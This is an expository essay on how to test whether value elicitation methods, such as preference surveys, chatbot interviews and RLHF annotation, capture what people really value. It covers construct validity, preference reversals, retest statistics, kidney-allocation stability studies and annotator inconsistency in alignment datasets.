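# How to Test Whether a Method for Eliciting Values Captured What People Really Value

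## What an elicitation method claims, and what could test the claim

Value elicitation means asking people what matters to them and recording the answers in a form that others can use. Economists do it to put a price on cleaner air or a protected wetland, and doctors do it when they help a patient choose between treatments. AI developers do it to decide how their systems should behave. They run surveys, pay people to compare pairs of replies, hold public consultations, and have language models interview members of the public. Each of these is an elicitation method, a procedure that turns what people say or choose into a record of their values or preferences.

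Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used chatbot interviews as part of a process they call Moral Graph Elicitation. One interview question was how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who writes that she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A second chatbot asked volunteers what they thought the reply should attend to, then wrote cards, each with a title, a short summary and a list of criteria. One criterion was whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without pushing some other agenda. Another was whether it helps her find people in her life with more experience. A developer would use the cards to train a model by rewarding replies that meet the criteria, though Klingefjord and colleagues left that step to future work.

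Nobody has an answer key to check the card against, and the volunteer may not be certain what she values. She may have approved the card because it sounded better than anything she would have said. She might have given a different answer last week, or to a human interviewer, and she might advise her own sister quite differently.

### Values and preferences

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, while a preference is a ranking of particular options on one occasion. Someone who picks the second of two chatbot replies has expressed a preference. They may have picked it because of a value, such as the conviction that people should make up their own minds about their lives, or for some other reason.

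Much of the psychological research on values follows the theory of Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* summarizes the theory as defining values as beliefs about desirable ends or ways of behaving that hold across situations, guide how people judge actions and events, and are ranked by importance. Schwartz listed ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) gives respondents short descriptions of other people and asks how much they resemble each person. Versions of it score 10 or 19 values. In health research, *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* similarly describes values as at least minimally consistent and stable, and affirmed by the person who holds them, while preferences are more fluid and shift as people gain information.

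Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to train a model. Annotators compare or rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to give replies that the second predicts annotators will favor.

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" in a narrower sense than Schwartz. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count a criterion people use in choosing as a value only if it is not merely instrumental. A person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend wants one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what she cherishes. They also attach each value to a kind of situation, and they split "honesty" into several values, since one person who is trying to be honest attends to the strength of her evidence and another to whether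 her words feel true to herself. A high PVQ score for benevolence is therefore a different kind of claim from a card about abortion advice, because the score is supposed to hold across a person's life and the card only in a certain sort of conversation.

### Judging a measure without an answer key

In psychological measurement, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is supposed to measure. A method can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, while a colleague takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same replies the same ratings every time, but a developer who meant "actionable" will still have measured the wrong thing. *Time after time, the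 best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* points out the same problem with the names of values, since one person reads "power" as social influence and another as wealth.

Often a tester can check a test against a criterion, the outcome it is meant to predict. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks can find out later whether the high scorers did the job well. For anxiety or hostility, there is no outcome that everyone would accept as the thing itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to test validity in such cases. They call the unobservable attribute a construct, and say its meaning comes from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things one can observe. These laws yield predictions, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that its scores fit them.

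Their worked example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that correlation needs no interpretation. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers rate them and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety theory. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both. No single correlation is decisive, but together they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

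The same procedure applies to the volunteer's card. If she cares that people choose for themselves, she should name that concern again next month, and it should rank high in both a questionnaire and an interview. She should favour replies that leave the decision open over replies that steer people. She should recognise the card as hers, but not claim just any well-written card a stranger hands her.

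Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that when a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory of the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one, and the investigator cannot tell which from the failure alone. They also treated validation as estimating *how much* of the variation in a test's scores the construct accounts for, rather than as a pass-or-fail verdict, and usually the investigator can only put bounds on that share. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowing arithmetic, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation concerns something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then 0.60² =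 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that creativity accounts for, and the true share lies between 36% and 84%.

They also held that researchers validate the inferences people draw from a test, not the test itself. A developer draws at least three inferences from the card, and each needs its own evidence: that the volunteer weighs these considerations in the case of abortion, that she would weigh them in similar cases, and that a model trained on them would give advice she approves of.

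### How alignment papers describe values

All of this requires people who use a measure to agree on what they mean by the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can then convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't.

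Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied what researchers mean by "values" in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values or intentions. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central topic. Two reviewers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defined value, whether it treated values as measurable, whether it identified them with preferences or with principles, and whether it said whose values they were. They also judged whether the paper's description was "thin", meaning purely instrumental and calculative, or "thick", meaning that it placed the value in the society of the people who hold it. For example, marking one of two replies as "less harmful" would be thin, while an account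 of what a certain community regards as harm, and why, would be thick.

The reviewers found neither a definition nor a description of values in 79% of the papers, yet 90% treated values as measurable. Some 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. The reviewers judged 66% of the descriptions thin and 3% thick.

Some of these counts are more reliable than others. Reviewers agreed with each other only 52.8% of the time on whether a paper's notion of value was thin or thick, so the two percentages for that question are rough. Agreement was higher on whether a paper defined value (75%) and on whether it worked with preferences or principles (86%). (Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for each question average nearer 70%.) The sample is also skewed toward preferences, because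 all four starting papers belong to the tradition of training models on human feedback, and papers that cite them were likely to work with preferences. This skew matters less for the finding that 79% of papers did not define value, since researchers in that tradition can still say what they take a value to be. The omission matters in practice because a developer who has not said what the record represents cannot say which result would count against it.

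### Three readings of "real values"

When people do spell out what they mean by someone's real values, they tend to mean one of three things.

They may mean a settled attitude, something the person already has and consults when asked. Eliciting it is then like taking a temperature. The reading may be wrong, but the temperature existed before anyone measured it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that RLHF implicitly relies on this view when it assumes that each annotator has a preference about a reply and that the annotation task captures it.

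They may instead mean a disposition that shows in what the person chooses. Economists take this view in the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer an agent's goals from behaviour, and Smart and colleagues trace the methods of RLHF to that theory. On this reading, the volunteer's interview is only a forecast of her conduct. The weakness of this reading is that people also choose out of habit, in a hurry, or without knowing what else was on offer, so an observer who infers values from choices alone will credit people with values they would not recognise as their own.

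They may instead mean what the person would accept on reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues' account of "wiser" values is close to this. One value is wiser than another for a person in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it against her other concerns. For example, a woman brought up to obey her elders might come to think that what mattered was hearing from someone who had lived through the same thing. This reading allows for moral learning, but it refers to a state of mind that may never come about, and different ways of prompting reflection might lead the same person to different conclusions.

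The three can differ within one person. The volunteer may sincerely say that people should decide for themselves, then put heavy pressure on her sister, and conclude a year later that the pressure was the loving thing to do.

### Whether there is anything to retrieve

In his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people already hold the values that researchers try to elicit. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. If most elicited preferences are constructed, the record describes a person's response to a particular question, and a different question would have produced a different record.

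The best-known evidence comes from gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of it, including an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered players two bets. The safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. When players chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they named their lowest selling price for each, 88% asked more for the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

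Write S for the safe bet, L for the long shot, and p(S) and p(L) for the prices a player names. Choosing S while pricing L higher means that S ≻ L and p(L) > p(S), where ≻ stands for "preferred to". If pricing and choosing both tap the same underlying ranking, a player should be indifferent (~) between a bet and its price, which gives

p(S) ~ S ≻ L ~ p(L) > p(S).

The player would have to prefer a smaller sum of money to a larger one. So either the preferences are circular or the two ways of asking do not measure the same thing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations and found that 10% of reversals came from circular preferences and 90% from the way of asking. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, whereas when they choose, they give more weight to the odds. When researchers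 replaced cash with prizes that are harder to price, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding, but they still got the reversals after allowing for 13 possible flaws. Later experimenters did eliminate the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in an interview about abortion advice.

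The pattern also appears in questions that are closer to values than bets are. Julie Irwin, Slovic and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and people tended to choose the air. When asked to put a sum of money on each, they tended to put the computer higher, and 41% reversed their preference between the two methods. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the nobler reasons favour clean air, whereas people asked for a price think of what computers cost.

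Slovic claims that people construct their preferences when decisions are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, but he does not say that they make up every answer. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value states of health, preferences seemed to develop during elicitation for only a minority of participants, and there was little sign that reflection altered them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they build specific preferences out of more basic values. On that view, the volunteer may well have a settled regard for other people's freedom but no settled opinion on what a chatbot should tell a frightened girl until a chatbot asks for one.

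Ghafouri and colleagues treat a constructed answer as partial signal, since it reveals which considerations mattered to the person at the time. They distinguish it from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no view at all, which carries no signal. But construction makes some evidence that seems to support a method hard to interpret. Participants in the abortion interviews said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them, but the chatbot may have helped them either discover it or construct it. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, writing about environmental surveys, thought designers should accept that they are helping people construct their values, and work as architects building a defensible answer rather than as archaeologists uncovering one.

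### Five tests and what each is good for

There is no answer key to check a person's recorded values against, so five tests serve as substitutes. Test-retest stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. Predictive validity is how well the record predicts choices that weren't used to make it. Endorsement is the person's agreement, on seeing the result, that it states what they value. A legitimacy rating is a participant's judgment of whether the process or its collective outcome was fair and deserves acceptance.

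Which of them matters most depends on what "real values" means.

| If a real value is... | the central test is... | and this would count against the record |
|---|---|---|
| a settled attitude | retest stability, with agreement across methods | a different answer next month, or on a different instrument |
| a disposition that shows in choices | prediction of later choices | conduct that the record fails to predict |
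| what the person would accept on reflection | endorsement, after time to think and a look at alternatives | rejection of the record once she has considered it |

Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives rewording, predicts what people do and is consistent with their related attitudes. They don't include endorsement. That makes sense if preferences are attitudes or dispositions, because a person's opinion of her own record is then just another answer to a question. But if values are what people accept on reflection, endorsement is the main criterion, and the list lacks it.

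The table has no row for legitimacy ratings because they concern the process, not what any one participant values. A person can think a consultation was fair and still find that it misrepresented her values. Legitimacy ratings become more important if procedures often help construct the preferences they record. There is then less of a prior preference for the record to match, so it matters more whether people had reason to accept the procedure.

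Even stability, which looks like the simplest of the five, means different things under different theories. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high stability can count for or against a measure, depending on the construct. If the volunteer's card states a settled attitude, she should give the same answer in a month. If it is supposed to state what she would think after learning more, and she has since sat with a friend who was making the decision on the card, an identical answer might mean only that she had memorised her first one.

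## Asking the same question again: test-retest stability

A retest repeats the interview at a later date and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If the volunteer's card about abortion advice records something she already thought, the second interview should produce much the same card.

Passing a retest proves little by itself, because a reliable method can still measure the wrong thing. Failing is more informative. If a person's answers change within a week, they are unlikely to agree with another method's results or predict what she does next year.

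### Designing a retest

For teams that collect ratings of AI replies, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. They would draw the repeats at random from each type of content and put at least 20 other items between the two showings, preferably with the second in a different session. For datasets that many others will rely on, they recommend that the same people re-rate 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks.

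Twenty repeated items are enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to rank one ordinary annotator above another. Suppose an annotator gives the same answer twice on 80% of items in the long run. Over 20 items, her standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so her score could easily fall between 62% and 98%. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to 72–88%.

People nearly always repeat their answers to easy questions, so a retest made up of easy questions will make any method look reliable. The retest should include questions people disagree about, since those are the ones a developer needs help with. A few easy questions are still useful as a control, because someone who changes her answers to those probably wasn't reading.

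The delay has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer and short enough that they have had no reason to change it. The length of the delay also limits how long the answers can be assumed to hold. If a developer plans to use the record for a year, agreement after three days is weak evidence that people would still give the same answers in the eleventh month.

To keep people from remembering their earlier answers, testers hide those answers, mix the repeated questions with new ones, and shuffle the layout. Swapping the left and right options also exposes people who always click on the same side. They would look perfectly stable if the sides never changed. But a changed answer may then be a response to the new layout. To check for this, testers can leave half the repeated questions in their original layout.

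### Choosing a statistic

The plainest statistic is percent agreement, the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times. When people answer the same item many times, some researchers instead report the share of the commoner answer, which they call stability. The two numbers are easy to confuse. Someone who picks option A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, has a stability of 86%. The chance that two of her answers match is the chance of two As plus the chance of two Bs:

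0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76.

Stability also can't fall below 50%, and even someone who answers by flipping a coin will usually score higher, because one answer tends to come up more often by luck. A coin-flipper averages about 59% when asked 20 times, 62% when asked ten times, and 75% when asked twice. A stability of 86% over 20 askings is therefore well above chance, but by 27 points rather than the 36 points that separate it from 50%.

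Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Suppose the 86% chooser answers many pairs in which the tester assigned the labels A and B at random. Each label then wins about half the time, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52.

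Kappa is misleading when one answer dominates. In *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating question-answering systems, two annotators checked 30 statements and disagreed on one. But one annotator had marked all 30 as supported, so the agreement expected by chance equaled the observed agreement (29/30), and kappa was exactly 0. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.97 for the same answers. This example compares two annotators, but the same problem arises in a retest if an annotator calls nearly everything harmless. Reporting raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figure lets readers see the problem.

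On rating scales, testers often count two answers as a match if they are close. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. This criterion is lenient, since two random ratings would meet it 52% of the time, but a full set of repeats would be unlikely to meet it by chance.

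Researchers who use questionnaires usually report the correlation between the first and second scores. This measures whether people keep their order relative to one another, but it doesn't detect a uniform shift. If everyone scores 20 points lower the second time, the correlation is still 1.

Retest correlations are also needed to interpret every other correlation. Random error in two measures weakens the relation between them by a known amount, called attenuation:

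r_observed = r_true × √(r_xx × r_yy),

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose people's values correlate 0.50 with some later behaviour, the values survey has a reliability of 0.70, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.60. The researcher will observe 0.50 × √0.42 = 0.32. Even if the values determined the behaviour completely, the observed correlation would be only 0.65. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root recovers the true one, provided that the errors in the two measures are independent. Two questionnaires that a person fills in on the same bad morning share some of their error, and the corrected figure will then be too high.

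### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested a method that developers have used to build moral judgments into software. People see pairs of imaginary patients and choose which one should get the only available kidney, and a model learns to imitate their choices. Surveys of this kind almost always question each person once, but this study asked people to come back for ten sessions over two weeks.

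Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled. In Study Two, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards, and their weight. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruited for Study One and 52 of the 82 recruited for Study Two.

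Half of the repeated pairs were designed to be uncontroversial and half to divide opinion. In one divisive pair, patient A would gain 25 years and had two dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

| Repeated pairs | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
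|---|---|---|
| Study One, three uncontroversial | 99–99.5% | 99–99.5% |
| Study One, two meant to divide opinion that did not | 92% | 94–95% |
| Study One, one controversial | 59% | 90% |
| Study Two, three uncontroversial | 99–99.7% | 99–99.6% |
| Study Two, three controversial | 53–72% | 86–88% |

Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs. On the controversial pairs, individual stability scores ranged from 50%, the lowest possible, to 100%. Allowing for that spread, two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair had, on average, about an 80% chance of matching. If a developer had surveyed these people only once, about one in five of their recorded choices on controversial pairs would have been different on another occasion.

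Haste doesn't explain the inconsistent answers, because participants took an average of one to five seconds longer on answers that departed from their usual choice than on those that matched it. The number of features they had to compare doesn't explain them either, since one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features and still had 99% stability.

Accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency either. After each choice in Study Two, a window named the patient who was about to receive the kidney and asked the participant to continue or go back. Participants went back in under 2% of trials for every repeated pair, including the controversial ones. After seeing the window several hundred times, some may have learned to click through it without reading. If they did read it, participants whose answers changed had confirmed opposite choices on different occasions.

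The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found is that some choices were close calls. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using the Bradley-Terry model:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ βⱼ (Aⱼ − Bⱼ),

where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two patients' values on feature j and βⱼ is the person's weight for it. The size of the sum measures how far apart the patients were in that person's eyes. On the controversial pairs, people were more stable when the gap was larger (r = 0.43).

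This analysis is partly circular because the weights came from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so someone who always chose patient A would get weights that favour A more strongly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this by fitting the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, and again found less stability on close calls. Its weakness is that Bradley-Terry weights shrink toward zero for people who answer erratically, which makes all their choices look close. Boerstler and colleagues had avoided that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length. Since the two analyses have different flaws but got the same result, answers probably are less stable on close calls.

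A developer needs a person's answers to hard pairs to learn where her preference switches from one patient to the other, but those are the answers she is least likely to repeat.

The repeated pairs make up only a tenth or a fifth of the data. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of each participant, used each model to predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs of Study Two, and counted how often the predictions from two of the same participant's sessions matched. For comparison, they did the same with models of different people and with a made-up participant who always followed a fixed list of priorities.

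| Models compared (Study Two) | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Two different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Two sessions of a perfectly consistent rule | 88.6% | 89.3% |

The rule in the last row does not change between sessions, but two models that each learn it from about 60 choices still disagree on 11% of pairs, so a perfect score was never possible. Real people score another 7 to 9 points lower, and only this additional gap may reflect actual inconsistency. The gap may overstate that inconsistency somewhat, because a strict list of priorities could be easier to learn from 60 choices than the trade-offs of a person who weighs five things at once.

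Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only 5 to 7 points more than they agreed with strangers. But the comparison is uneven, because each model of a different person learned from all of that person's sessions, while each model in the first row learned from only one session and so contains more error. With equal amounts of data, the gap in agreement should be wider.

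Keswani and colleagues ran their follow-up with eight patient features and three to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. This was close to the earlier result, and the sample was much larger. Both studies' figures exclude people who dropped out. If the people who kept returning were also more careful, the general public would be less stable than these participants were.

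### People with no view

Participants in the kidney studies clearly had views about who should get a kidney, since hardly any of them wavered when one patient had a much stronger claim. Political surveys revealed a different kind of instability. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several policy issues correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to measure, and gave these answers, the original "non-attitudes", to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

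Later research found that non-attitudes also lack the other marks of a genuine preference. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers shifts sharply, because people who would otherwise have picked an answer choose that option instead. Even well-informed people produce non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

This matters for AI developers because a forced choice hides a lack of opinion. An annotator who has no view on which of two replies is more respectful must still pick one, and that choice looks the same in the data as one based on deep conviction. If enough annotators do this, their answers average out near 50:50, and a developer may wrongly conclude that society is divided over its values.

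### Repeated ratings in RLHF data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human judgments about AI. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider recorded from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed as a retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where one person had happened to rate very similar items. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

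By that standard, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. That figure is questionable. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of those conflict. PRISM participants rated up to four different replies to each opening prompt, which alone would produce tens of thousands of pairs with identical prompts. If the 56% comes from this larger pool, it mostly reflects people giving different scores to better and worse answers, as they were supposed to.

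#### Identical replies with different scores

The most striking cases are 44 in which the same person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One annotator rated a standard response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

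| Category | Cases | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | greetings, thanks, plain facts |
| Constructed preference | 14 | replies that one could fairly call either balanced or evasive |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which the annotator seems not to have read |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | a model agreeing with a political statement |

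The 57% applies only to these 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They acknowledge that it gives no base rate for non-attitudes among all annotations. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude also results partly from how they classified cases. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the content, and greetings are the obvious example of such content.

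Treating these ratings as a retest has further problems. PRISM participants finished the whole task in 70 minutes on average, so they probably gave the ratings minutes apart. In the opening turn, they also compared replies from up to four models. The same greeting might score 90 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a friendlier one, even if the participant's tastes had not changed.

In later turns the screen showed two replies sampled from the same model, so the two could be identical. Some of the 44 cases look like this. One annotator wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," then gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, a paragraph about investment tips. The two copies probably appeared side by side, each with its own slider, and the annotator assumed they should get different scores. It seems unlikely that the annotator typed that sentence in two conversations and got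 the same paragraph both times. If the copies did appear together, the different scores come from a flaw in the rating task and are little evidence of whether the annotator had a view.

#### Similar prompts with different wording

PluriHarms contains no identical items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test framing, meaning whether people respond to the wording of a request or to its substance. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the prompts in three of the pairs equivalent. For those three pairs, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but annotators rated the other prompt worse by more than 15 points 8% of the time.

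The paired prompts may not be "equivalent", given how Li and colleagues made them. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, graded from harmless to harmful, and kept at most two. Two closely similar prompts are therefore likely to be versions of the same original that were meant to differ in harm. Annotators rated the two reactor prompts 80 and 65 on average, so as a group they did see a difference. A single person's swing from 100 to 0 is still hard to justify, but some of the smaller gaps may have been sensible responses to different requests. Seven pairs, with expected answers set by one researcher, are also too few to show how common framing effects are.

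#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels a developer would end up with. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points.

PluriHarms has no retests, so the filter instead divides the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or child safety, by the variance of randomly chosen sets of the same person's ratings. A high ratio is supposed to indicate unstable judgment, but the prompts within a theme range from mild to severe by design. Someone who reads closely and gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a plan for stalking will have a high variance within the theme, while someone who gives 60 to everything about privacy will have none. The filter may therefore remove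 some of the most discerning annotators.

The two effects are also smaller than they first appear. The 13.2-point difference is between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much. To measure the effect on verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority view. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 of 150 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of these, 28 prompts. Filtering normally means keeping only the consistent half, which changed the majority on 17 prompts, or 11%.

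Even that figure lacks a baseline. Nearly two thirds of the prompts in PluriHarms were chosen from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift is enough to tip a majority, so panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would change some verdicts too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 11% is due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a trained model.

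#### A real retest, and a proposal to make it routine

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered details about them, reports a cleaner test. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

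When asked again, people repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better." The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences in their reward model, and they used the 74% as a retest ceiling for judging the model's accuracy. But there were so few comparisons that the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance, and the overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s. The result is notable because these people were judging answers to their own questions, on which they should have been more likely than anyone else to have opinions.

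Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using retests to monitor annotators. An employer would slip duplicate items into each annotator's workload and base part of their pay on how often the two answers match. The usual alternative is to have an expert check a sample of the work, but annotators can reasonably disagree with experts about preferences. For three of four datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell careful from careless work.

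In their model, an annotator attends to a share η of the items and guesses on the rest. Even when attending, she gives what amounts to a random second answer with probability δ. The chance that her two answers match is then

P(match) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Duplicates measure only the product η(1 − δ), so an employer who wants to know η must assume a value for δ. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a committed annotator, but the other retests suggest that it depends heavily on the material. In the memory study, the match rate of 68% implies that η(1 − δ) = 0.36. An employer who assumed δ was zero would conclude that participants paid attention to only 36% of the items, but the match rate would be the same if they had attended to every item and δ was 0.64. Paying for consistency without knowing δ would penalise people for answering hard questions inconsistently, and would reward anyone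 who adopted a simple rule such as picking the longer reply.

### What a changed answer can mean

A single retest can't settle which explanation is right. If each comparison has two possible answers, the 68% agreement could mean that everyone had a mild preference and chose the reply they preferred 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or people may have had firm views on 36% of the comparisons and flipped a coin on the others, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. In the first case, a developer could make good use of the answers by collecting several from each person, but in the second, most of the answers are worthless however many she collects.

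A third session would not help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that people would give the same answer all three times on 52% of comparisons. Ten sessions would distinguish them easily, because mild leanings would produce ten identical answers on 11% of comparisons, while the mixture of firm views and coin-flips would do so on 36%. The kidney data from ten sessions fit neither extreme. On each controversial pair in Study Two, some people never changed their answer, a few chose each option about half the time, and many were spread out in between.

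The order of the answers matters too. Someone who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five has a stability of 50%, the lowest possible, but has probably changed her mind once and permanently. Plotting agreement against the time between sessions reveals such changes. If people are learning, agreement should fall as the gap grows, whereas if the cause is noise, indifference or the lack of a view, two answers a day apart should match no more often than two answers a fortnight apart.

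| Explanation | Pattern in the repeated answers | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | changes on easy items as well as hard ones, at any gap | attention checks, response times |
| Indifference | changes only where the person rates the options about equal, at any gap | offer "about the same" as an answer |
| No view | changes across a whole topic, at any gap | offer "don't know"; see whether answers to related questions fit together |
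| Learning | early answers match each other, late answers match each other, and the two sets differ | ask what changed |

Keswani and colleagues found signs of both noise and learning. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12. For the least stable participants, models trained on three of the four starting sessions tested also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. There was therefore some drift over the study's span of at most two weeks, but most of the instability was unrelated to the passage of time.

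The more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features. This may be because they worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or because they were tired of reading about eight features in 60 pairs, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

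Indifference should be treated separately from measurement error. Someone who sees two patients as equally deserving and picks one at random has a stable view that a forced choice can't express. Allowing ties would record that view correctly, but it wouldn't settle what a hospital's software should do with a tie, since the outcome still matters to the patients.

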